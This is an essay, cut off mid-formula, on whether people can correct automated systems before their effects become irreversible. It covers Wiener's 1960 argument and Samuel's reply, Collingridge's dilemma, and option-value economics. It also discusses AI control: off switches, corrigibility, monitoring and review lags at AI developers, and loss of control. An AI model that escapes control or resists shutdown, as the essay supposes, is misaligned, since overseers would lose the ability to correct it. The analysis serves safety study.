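# Whether people can still correct automated systems once their effects are irreversible

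## What Wiener argued in 1960

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His four-page article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* appeared in the journal *Science* on 6 May 1960. He adapted it from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959 to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Its central claim is that people may be free in theory to criticise a machine but do so too late to matter. Criticism here means understanding and judging what a machine is doing. Correction depends on criticism, and means any act that changes, stops or reverses what the machine does or has done.

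Wiener came to the subject partly through his work during the Second World War on fire control, the problem of aiming a gun at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Afterwards he became careful about what he shared and with whom. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his reason, which was that he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people and so had to answer for where his ideas went. The worry behind the article dates from some fifteen years before he published it, when the war was still on and he had begun to connect the high-speed computer with the automatic factory. He wondered then whether his first duty was to warn others about it.

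### The steps of the argument

Wiener starts from a belief that he attributes to the man in the street. Nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and therefore a machine stays open to human interference, and to a change of policy, at any time. He rejects the whole attitude. His case against the second half of it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines can exceed some of the limits of their designers. His evidence was a checkers program at IBM that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.
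2. People can perhaps understand any machine they build, sooner or later. Wiener is willing to grant this in principle.
3. Nothing guarantees that the understanding takes less time than the machine's operation, or even that it comes within any given number of years or generations.
4. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people.
5. So people may understand what a machine did only when the task is long over, and their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".
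6. If criticism is to head off a disaster, then, it has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which compares two durations and so holds for some machines and tasks but not others. It can apply to a machine that people understand in principle, as step 2 allows, and to one that is no more intelligent than people. Wiener thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain did better. If a payroll program finishes in an hour and somebody spots a mistake a week later, the case satisfies every step on the list, but usually the only harm is that a second payslip has to be issued. Late criticism is therefore dangerous only when some further condition is also met.

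Wiener also uses game-playing programs to explain why understanding lags. The simplest program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces lost and mobility, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning program stops from time to time to review the record of past games and resets the weights to values associated with winning. A further level can be added to judge how much of the past is still worth learning from, and each level needs a longer record than the one below. The designer wrote the learning procedure but did not choose the resulting weights. Wiener objects that the designer and operator therefore lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He links this loss specifically to the difficulty of foreseeing harm outside the frame of the game while the machine is still running and someone could still step in.

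### Speed, missing data and irrevocability

Near the end of the article, Wiener warns about a machine that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started it, because its action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to intervene before it is complete. The warning combines three conditions that can occur separately: speed, irrevocability and a lack of data. Hardly any of his own examples meets all three.

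Wiener treats the missing data most carefully. He says that human action is feedback action, meaning that people act, look at the result and adjust. Somebody with the power to change the machine's course therefore also needs the information to know when to use it. He compares the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia. Unlike a paralysed patient, who cannot move his muscles, a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves. But he gets no signals about the position of his limbs, so he cannot tell whether he is about to fall, and he cannot stand up. An operator with a working off switch is in the same position if he doesn't know when to press it, and a better switch would not help him.

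*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on AI governance, makes a similar distinction. It uses "technical control" for whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, and "institutional control" for whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that somebody should. Wiener had already discussed information and time in his 1960 article, but he hardly touched on whether the person who sees the danger has permission to act on it, so authority and independence are additions.

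The sorcerer's apprentice fits the point less well than Wiener seems to think. In Goethe's poem, the boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener imagines him drowning before he can find the right charm in his master's spell books. But the boy can see the water rising, so he has enough data about the danger. He lacks a way to stop the broom and the time to look for one, which is closer to paralysis than to ataxia. The remedy is also different, since he should have learned how to stop the broom before he enchanted it.

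In the bottle factory example, by contrast, the owner has time to act but lacks the information he needs. He programs the factory for maximum productivity, and an enormous stock of unsalable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone could have shut the factory down on any day of those six months, but the data showing that it should be shut down were in the market and reached the owner late. A warehouse full of bottles is not strictly irreversible, though the owner's bankruptcy may be. Wiener's problem can therefore arise even when a machine is slow enough for people to stop, if they learn about the damage too late.

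Wiener's example of an irrevocable action was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, people would train them on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what people wanted for their country, the machine might produce a nominal victory on points at the cost of national survival.

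Wiener concludes that when all three conditions hold, people must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The conditions matter because people who can still step in can repair a badly stated purpose once they see its effects. Without that chance, they get whatever they asked for. He illustrates this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200. The money comes as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

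People are also bad at getting the purpose right in advance, and Wiener explained why in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). He observed that people normally realise their wishes by comparing their progress with what they expected at each intermediate stage, so that "we can turn back before it is too late". They find out what they want partly by seeing what they are getting. If the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached the final goal, they lose this chance to correct course and must foresee every step, rather than a few at a time. Wiener's 1960 conclusion therefore requires complete foresight in the cases where people cannot adjust their aims along the way.

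### "We can turn them off"

In chapter IX of the second edition (1961) of *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, Wiener writes that he has often heard that learning machines add no new dangers because their owners can switch them off at will. He doubts this. To switch a machine off in time, people must know whether the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will. The fact that a checkers program can beat its programmer already implies this. He adds that the speed of digital machines makes it harder to perceive the signs of danger and think them through.

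He then retells the apprentice's story and adds a detail that the article left out. In desperation, the boy breaks the broomstick over his knee, and each half keeps fetching water. This is a good example of a correction by someone who can act but does not understand the mechanism.

In his 1961 answer, Wiener assumes a perfectly obedient machine and a person who does not know when to give the order. He does not claim that the switch would fail or that a machine would act to protect itself. He comes closer to that idea in the 1960 article, where he says that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and recalls the clever Greek slave who must often have ended up directing his Roman master. Later work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown without working against them, addresses that worry.

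Wiener's argument shows that an off switch fails if people wait for evidence of danger before using it, but the argument is much weaker against a switch used by a fixed rule. Somebody who cannot tell whether the danger point has come can still turn the machine off on a schedule, or whenever some crude measure passes a limit, and lose only the work the machine would have done in the meantime. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped production each month until he had sold the previous month's bottles.

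Wiener seems to have partly seen this. In *God and Golem* he says that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car regulated by photoelectric feedback devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree. He also discusses failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, such as a pump that breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding under pressure. He accepts these devices against a danger that people already understand, but thinks them of very little value against one that nobody has recognised, because dangerous contingencies "do not bear a label on their face". That is a fair objection to the monthly stop at the bottle factory, since somebody would have had to think of unsold bottles first. It is weaker against a rule that halts everything at regular intervals while people look around, because such a rule takes time but needs very little foresight.

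### Two controllers on different time scales

Wiener argues that people and fast machines work on such different time scales that coordinating them is seriously difficult. He says the same sort of problem arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. His example of a case where the human is faster is science, in which he reckons that 50 years are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist will mostly not live to see the results of his work, and he can judge only partly, and with a difficult effort of imagination, whether it serves the ends he cares about. Wiener concludes that even someone who believes incomplete knowledge is better than none cannot always justify rushing to use each new power as fast as possible.

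If the remark is right, better alarms and more staff can help people keep up with a fast machine, but they do nothing about a consequence that takes decades to appear. The other remedy is to hold the machine to a human pace, but the faster the machine, the more this slows it down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure from the AI developer Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The report points out that once most of a process runs automatically, the human steps set its speed, and removing each further one brings a larger gain than removing the last. Competition then pushes companies to remove them. The report also quotes the head of OpenAI, another AI developer, who warned the United Nations Security Council that AI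 might outpace people's ability to follow events and to step in when they have to. This is very nearly how Wiener put it 66 years earlier.

### Correction time and the window for intervention

Wiener's claim compares two durations, called here correction time and the window for intervention. Correction time is the time people need to notice a fault, understand it, decide, act, and have the act take effect. The window for intervention runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when someone can still prevent or undo its effect. Correction succeeds if correction time is shorter than the window.

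Wiener gives the example of a driver whose car may run head-on into a wall before he can take in what his senses tell him and stop. Wiener gives no numbers, but suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the driver takes 1.5 s to react, and the brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s². The car covers 30 × 1.5 = 45 m while he reacts. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 900/15 = 60 m, so he needs 105 m in all. If the driver first sees the wall at 80 m, only 35 m are left when he starts to brake, and the car hits the wall at √(30² − 2 × 7.5 × 35) = √375, or about 19 m/s.

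This driver is neither paralysed nor ataxic. He sees the wall, knows what it means, has good brakes and does the right thing. But he needs 60 m to brake, so he has to begin within the first 20 m, which the car covers in 0.67 s, and he takes 1.5 s to react. (The 0.67 s already allows for the four seconds of braking, so they should not be added to his reaction time as well.) He would stop in time if he reacted quickly enough, could see the wall from 105 m, or were driving at 25 m/s, a speed from which he can stop in just under 80 m. Stronger brakes would not save him, at least on ordinary tyres, because stopping in the last 35 m requires a deceleration of nearly 13 m/s².

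The late braking still cut the car's energy at impact to about 42% of what it would otherwise have been, which may make a great difference to the people inside. Wiener's word "ineffective" suggests that correction either arrives in time or does nothing, but many harms can be reduced even when correction comes too late to prevent them.

Car makers have turned the comparison into a design rule. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval", which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The total time that the system takes to detect the fault and then reach a safe state must be less than this interval, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out. Because the interval is a minimum,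 engineers design for the shortest window that could occur, not a typical one. They can record definitely when a fault occurred, but the moment at which the hazard begins is still a subjective judgement, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. That moment is unlikely to be clearer for a factory or a war. The standard's interval is also narrower than the window defined above, because it closes at the hazardous event, whereas a window for intervention stays open after the harm if somebody can still reverse it.

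For AI systems the delays are longer and less regular. Pistillo and colleagues divide the correction of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement, into three lags: from the agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. They illustrate these with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. About nine tenths of the total time, which was at most 2 hours and 48 minutes, passed after the human review began, so a faster alarm would have saved very little time. The three figures do not show whether the time after the review began went on understanding the behaviour, deciding what to do or shutting down the run.

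Correction also takes longer when many faults arrive at once. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week. An incident that raised 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks to review at that rate. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers could plausibly work faster in an emergency, but say it is unclear whether this would be enough.

### Kinds of irreversibility

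Wiener uses "irrevocable" rather loosely, and his examples cover several situations that call for different responses. Strictly, an effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it with any amount of money or effort that people could bear. The son's death in "The Monkey's Paw" meets this definition, but the unsold bottles do not, because melting them down is only expensive.

A process can be impossible to stop even when its effects can be undone. Nobody can stop the broom until the master comes home, but the water it spills can be mopped up. Wiener gave a much larger example of an unstoppable process in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report of 24 February 1964, less than a month before his death. Asked whether it was too late to halt the drive towards automation, he replied that what people had done was irrevocable, because they could never destroy the possibility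 of using computers. He compared them to Adam and Eve after the fruit. But he insisted that people still had to decide whether to use the machines, that not using them might be wiser in particular situations, and that societies had restrained an advance more than once before. A process can also stop and leave damage that can't be undone, as when a car hits a wall.

Loss of the corrector occurs when a failure removes the people or institutions that would have to correct it, or takes away their power to do so. When the interviewer asked whether man was changing his environment beyond his capacity to adjust, Wiener said that we would know soon enough, then corrected himself: "Or we won't know—we won't be here." Such a loss differs in kind from the death in the factory, which is just as final for the son but leaves managers, lawmakers and other workers free to put a guard on the machine. The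 apprentice survives because someone more competent walks in, a rescue that Wiener himself calls a *deus ex machina*. After loss of the corrector, nobody can step in this way. Pistillo and colleagues draw a related distinction for AI between "strict" loss of control and "bounded" loss of control, which may cause great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.

### What correction can do

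People can prevent a harm, stop it while it is under way, undo it, compensate for it, or use it to govern the next case. "The Monkey's Paw" illustrates all five. A better-worded wish would have prevented the son's death. His employer compensates the parents with £200 without admitting responsibility. The parents try to undo the death by wishing him back, but a ghost knocks at the door. They use their last wish to stop this new harm. The paw's previous owner, a sergeant-major who had brought it from India, had earlier tried to govern the next case. In the version Wiener tells in *Cybernetics*, he threw the paw into the fire, but his friend pulled it out.

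Each of the five has its own deadline, and prevention has the earliest. Where nobody can reverse a decision, that deadline may be the only one that matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over such decisions only if they can prevent or constrain them before the consequences become effectively irreversible. People can stop a process while it is still running, and undo its effect as long as they can do so without excessive expense or harm. Compensation has almost no deadline, but it doesn't restore what was lost, and both the payer and the recipient must be alive.

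The fifth shows a limit to Wiener's formula. Criticism that arrives after a task is over is too late for that task but may still help with the next one. Engineers rely on this. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the intervals of ISO 26262 to networks of connected devices and adds a post-mortem, which engineers use to work out a better reaction to the next fault. Wiener's learning machines also improve by going back over lost games. How much this helps depends on how closely the next case resembles the last and on whether anyone is left to face it. In nuclear war, Wiener argued, gaining enough experience to program a machine properly "would probably see humanity already wiped out", and the weapons would in any case have changed too much by then for the lessons to apply.

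## The reply that a machine only does what it is told

On 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared, IBM computer scientist Arthur Samuel published a refutation of it in *Science*. Samuel knew the evidence better than Wiener did, because he had written the checkers program that Wiener relied on. He defended, almost word for word, the popular belief about machines that Wiener had begun by rejecting.

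Samuel's central passage appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either those its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified, and that it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. According to Samuel, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do.

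The subsidiary intentions make this a much better argument than the popular version. The claim that machines only follow orders step by step is easy to refute, because a learning program does many things that nobody wrote down. Samuel allows for such behaviour, provided that the programmer's rules lead to it from something the programmer did write down. Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (*Fortune*, 1964) that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, to modify the way they modify rules, and even to instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. Samuel thought none of this would give a machine a will of its own, because people would first have to show it how to do these things.

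### How the checkers program worked

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described two ways of making a computer learn checkers. Both built on an ordinary checkers-playing program, which ran on an IBM 704 and took about 30 seconds a move.

No computer could play by trying everything. Samuel put a complete exploration of the game at about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. The program instead looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, and went further when pieces were about to change hands, up to a limit of 20. It then gave each position it reached a score, which was a weighted sum:

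score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures how far one side is ahead of the other on some feature of the board, such as mobility, and each w is the weight of that feature. To choose a move, the program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +5 and −3, and another allows replies that lead to +1 and +2. The first move is worth −3 and the second +1, so the program plays the second.

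The simpler kind of learning was by rote. The program saved positions from past games with the scores it had calculated for them. When a later search reached one of these positions at its depth limit, the stored score already took several further moves into account, so the program in effect searched further ahead. By 1959 it had about 53,000 positions on tape and played like a rather better-than-average novice.

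The other kind of learning changed the weights. After each move, the program compared its score for an earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the features that had favoured the earlier position probably deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it less. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha did worse than Beta a set number of times, usually three, the program cut Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from weights that weren't working. The program also chose which 16 of 38 features to use.

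In a test series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 features. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Two came back to the top of the list with their signs reversed, so what had counted for a position now counted against it.

Wiener said that programs like this one could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours (Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10), and he concluded that they escaped the completely effective control of their makers. That inference is weak, because Samuel was, by his own admission, not a very good checkers player, and the program was not as strong as its reputation. It won a famous game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the foremost players in the United States. But according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey's tournament results never justified the billing, and he won the rematch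 with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

Even an unbeatable checkers program would not have been beyond anyone's control just because it won. Samuel could freeze its learning to test it, and could restore it by hand to an earlier state if he saw the learning going wrong. The program supports only the narrower claim that Samuel could not have predicted its final weights.

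### Where a purpose comes from and where it leads

Samuel's claim is about where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener's is about whether anybody can foresee the results of pursuing them, or follow what is happening in time to step in. Both claims can be true of the same machine, as they were of the checkers program.

Samuel's own paper contains an example. He did not let the program alter the weight on piece advantage, because that term defined the task. If the experimenter reversed its sign, Samuel noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away. This supports Samuel's view that the purpose comes from the experimenter, but it also illustrates Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine. An experimenter who got the sign wrong by accident would have a program that grew more skilled at doing the opposite of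 what he wanted. Samuel wrote of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", but in this case the programmer would have specified something he did not intend.

"Put in" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people's instructions determine the output, or that people know what the output will be. The rules of checkers determine the result of best play from any position, but nobody in 1960 could have worked it out for most positions. Samuel made a similar point when he wrote that checkers is not deterministic "in the practical sense", since no known procedure could guarantee a win or a draw. If he had applied this to his program's behaviour as well as to the game, he would have come close to Wiener's position.

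Samuel and Wiener also agreed more about the source of the danger than their exchange in *Science* suggests. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a set of comments on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's view that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes a similar remark, in which Wiener traces the danger to what man makes of the machine. Still, Samuel had some reason to read the 1960 article as he did. In it, Wiener wrote about machines escaping control and said that the catastrophe foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines come to dominate people, was getting nearer.

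Whether machines have a will doesn't settle the question either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early AI researchers, accepted the view that Samuel had presented as absurd. Burck reports that they considered a person no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterward. If they were right, people's purposes also come from somewhere else, yet parents cannot foresee or prevent everything their children do.

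### Do Samuel's premises answer the point about timing?

Even if Samuel was right on every point, people may not be able to understand what a machine is doing before it has finished, and one of his own explanations suggests that they often can't. He insisted to Burck that the program used no information or technique that a man could not know, and that it beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to make the machine seem less impressive, but this difference in speed is what worried Wiener.

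Years may be an exaggeration. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) reports that the program took about five minutes to evaluate 66,000 positions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 183 hours, or 23 eight-hour working days. But a critic need not retrace every step, because a strong player can often see quickly that a move is bad. This is probably the best reason to think that human criticism can sometimes keep up with a faster machine.

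Human criticism did not keep up with Samuel's checkers program in its game against Nealey. In his notes on the game, Samuel praised the program's 25th move as a masterstroke that made its win certain. In a 1997 book quoted on the University of Alberta page, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer called the same move a terrible blunder that would have let Nealey draw. As far as Schaeffer knew, nobody had pointed this out in print before. Samuel had misjudged a move by his own program, in a game whose rules he knew completely. The criticism came 35 years later, a delay that did no harm because only a game of checkers was at stake.

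Samuel had a reply that, if true, would answer the point about timing. He told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than duplicating the intelligence it simulates. People's control over a mechanical brain would therefore grow with their understanding. On this view, the understanding cannot come too late, because nobody could have built the machine without it.

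Samuel's own program is evidence against this. He understood the learning procedure but much less of what the program learned. Checkers experts seemed to use some concepts that he never managed to define, and he found some of the program's features more or less by accident. Apparently nobody knew enough about checkers to draw up a proper list of features, so he included a large, overlapping one in the hope of covering everything that mattered. He expected people to have the same problem when they applied such techniques to real life. Even the procedure sometimes surprised him. An early version compared new scores with out-of-date ones, which had seemed a trivial point but caused oscillations like those in an electrical circuit with long delays in its feedback loop. He then corrected the fault.

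Samuel acknowledged one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) come to only about $10 billion. In 1959 Samuel had chosen not to use randomly connected networks that learn from reward and punishment. He expected them to lead to general-purpose learning machines one day, but thought practical ones were a long way off. Today's large AI systems are much closer to those networks than to his program, which used a list of features chosen by hand, so his claim that somebody must first show the machine how to proceed applies to less of what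 they do.

His premise that a machine does nothing until instructed is more useful against Wiener. It implies that people always have complete control before the machine starts, however fast it runs afterwards. In principle, they can therefore always prevent harm in time by not switching it on, but in practice they can do this only for dangers they foresee, unless they are willing to leave the machine off on suspicion alone. Wiener's own conclusion, that people must get the purpose right beforehand, also relies on this early control, though he was much less confident that they would use it well.

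### Samuel's verdict in 1981

Samuel returned to the subject in March 1981, after P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, sent him Wiener's early paper for comment. Samuel thought the paper level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". The abstract of Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) had already described the field as neither a myth nor a threat to man.

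Twenty-one years of growing computer use, with a large benefit and no catastrophe, is evidence against some of what Wiener expected. Samuel could reasonably have asked where the learning machines were that would help decide on nuclear war. But Wiener's main claim concerned only machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, and Samuel's comments contain no example of a learning machine like that. By his account, the automatic factory Wiener imagined was still not fully realised, and people had mostly used computers to store and process information, where somebody can often read the output before acting on it. The record up to 1981 is therefore evidence about whether computers in general would do great harm, but it shows little about what happens when nobody has time to check them.

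Samuel also gave up a belief that he thought had helped make Wiener complacent in the early 1950s, that computers would always be far simpler than brains. He reported that chips with a million circuit elements were on the way, and in the drafts he kept with his letter to Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that the computer was a million times faster than the brain. He still held that Wiener's early conclusion was valid. This was consistent, because his own confidence rested on the machine's lack of a will. But Wiener's 1960 argument applies directly to a machine that has no will and is a million times faster than a brain.

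### Responsibility without control

In one of those drafts, Samuel complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". This part of his view holds up best. If a machine's purposes all come from people, they can't blame the machine or excuse themselves because nobody could have stopped it in time. Someone who starts a machine knowing he won't be able to follow it has to answer for that decision, much as a driver who sees a wall too late to brake has to answer for his speed.

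Samuel's responsibility depends partly on what he could have known. He knew that he could not predict the weights, but he was working on checkers, where bad weights lose a game. If he had given the same procedure control over something with irreversible effects, he would have been responsible for taking the risk, even if he could not have predicted the particular harm. It is harder to blame people for a danger that nobody had recognised, though one might still expect them to pay for the damage.

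In his argument, Samuel names only the programmer, but in practice any of several people might be responsible. A program might play give-away checkers because its programmer made a mistake, or because an operator later changed the sign and told no one. The moves would be the same in both cases, so identifying who was responsible would require a record of who set the sign and when.

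## The view that decisions should be kept reversible

Wiener and Samuel both relied on the time before a machine starts, when people still have complete control over it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, pointed out that this is also when people know least about what it will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

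Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but change is difficult because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies have come to depend on the car and would have to change with it.

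The dilemma extends Wiener's problem to cases where no machine works faster than people. As a technology spreads, people need less time to notice and understand a fault but more time to act on it, so correcting it may never be quick. The dilemma is also milder than Wiener's problem, since a change can be costly and slow without being impossible. Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented both the lead additive for petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that depleted the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both, which stopped further harm but could not undo the lead poisoning people had already suffered.

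### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting harms earlier, as most attempts do. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people will always make mistakes and can never fully justify a decision beforehand, so they should limit the harm their mistakes do. He called a decision "highly corrigible" if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was wrong, and if the harm it causes is small and can be undone just as quickly. He regarded making such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. AI researchers later applied the word "corrigible" to machines.

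Collingridge distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Many small power stations leave people with more choices than a few huge ones, though they give up economies of scale. When nobody knew how much correcting a mistake would cost, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because people would lose less money by abandoning it.

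A decision can be easy to reverse and still go uncorrected because nobody sees that it is wrong. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand, to be safe, and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast seems to have been right. Experts can also hide errors. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. Exposing errors quickly therefore requires critics who are independent of the people or organisations that made the decision.

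*The Social Control of Technology* drew mostly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of later practice and finds it real but less disabling than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators did not need to understand every new engine to know what its exhaust would do. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators acted, but they did catch up. The article adds that this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. This is evidence that late correction works when damage builds up slowly, but Wiener was worried about a different kind of case.

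Nuclear power is a harder case for Collingridge, who thought it was the strongest example of his dilemma. It has nearly every feature he distrusted, yet the article counts its operation as a success, apart from the unsolved risks of waste and weapons. Designers built in several layers of protection, and competent organisations ran a fairly small number of plants. They relied more on preventing accidents and containing failures than on being able to change course. But Collingridge was also concerned with the cost of abandoning a large technology if choosing it proves to be a mistake, and a good safety record doesn't address that concern.

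The article found risks harder to manage when a technology caused harm in a newly discovered way, when the harm depended on how people chose to use the technology, or when the technology was too loosely defined for rules to target accurately. It lists AI among the loosely defined technologies.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists had reached a similar conclusion a few years earlier by assigning a value to flexibility. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people could either preserve or develop. People who preserve the land can still develop it if they later find that they don't value it much, but people who develop it can't get the wilderness back if they find that they valued it. The chance of learning more therefore adds to the value of preservation. This added value, which Arrow and Fisher called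 quasi-option value, exists even if nobody dislikes risk.

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) made the same argument about a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

For example, suppose a company can deploy a system that it can never withdraw. The system earns 10 now. Later it earns 100 if it is safe (probability 0.8) or loses 300 if it is harmful. If the company waits, it gives up the 10.

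| Choice | Result if safe (0.8) | Result if harmful (0.2) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 110 | −290 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if harmful | 110 | 10 | 90 |

A planner who uses averages calculates a later gain of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Deploying now then seems to earn 30 and waiting only 20, so he deploys. He makes the mistake Henry described, because he ignores that someone who waits and learns can take the 100 and refuse the −300. Learning raises the value of waiting from 20 to 80, so the quasi-option value is 60, six times the 10 lost by waiting.

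The best choice in the table is to deploy at once and keep the power to withdraw, but its payoff is 90 only if withdrawal is free and always comes before any of the loss. If withdrawal works only with probability r, deploying earns 30 + 60r, which beats waiting for certain knowledge only when r is above 5/6. A company that is 75% confident its off switch will work would therefore do better to wait, if waiting would settle the question.

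### When understanding does not arrive

Waiting earns 80 only if the company learns the truth in time. Suppose it does so with probability q and otherwise deploys anyway. Waiting is then worth

80q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 60q

and beats deploying at once only if 20 + 60q is more than 30, so q must exceed 1/6. Below that, the company gives up 10 for information that it will probably never get. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule for investments that nobody can reverse, which is to go ahead only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. Here the company compares 10 with 60q.

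Wiener warned, in effect, that q may be very small. If he was right, the case for delay alone is weaker. A company that waits a year without studying the system loses a year's earnings and then faces the same gamble. The case made in 2026 for slowing AI development therefore depends partly on what people would do with the time.

However, a low q does not always favour going ahead. A company that learns nothing deploys because the average later result is positive. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 300, that average would be −20, and the company should never deploy. Deploying at once would lose 10 on average, so waiting would be better even if q were zero. The less people expect to learn, the more their decision depends on what they believed at the start.

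### Economic models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, a disaster that does damage in proportion to the technology's capability. A sector already using it at that point may be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is.

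In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman work out with numbers, a sector should adopt when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (δ − 1)N/(r − h)]

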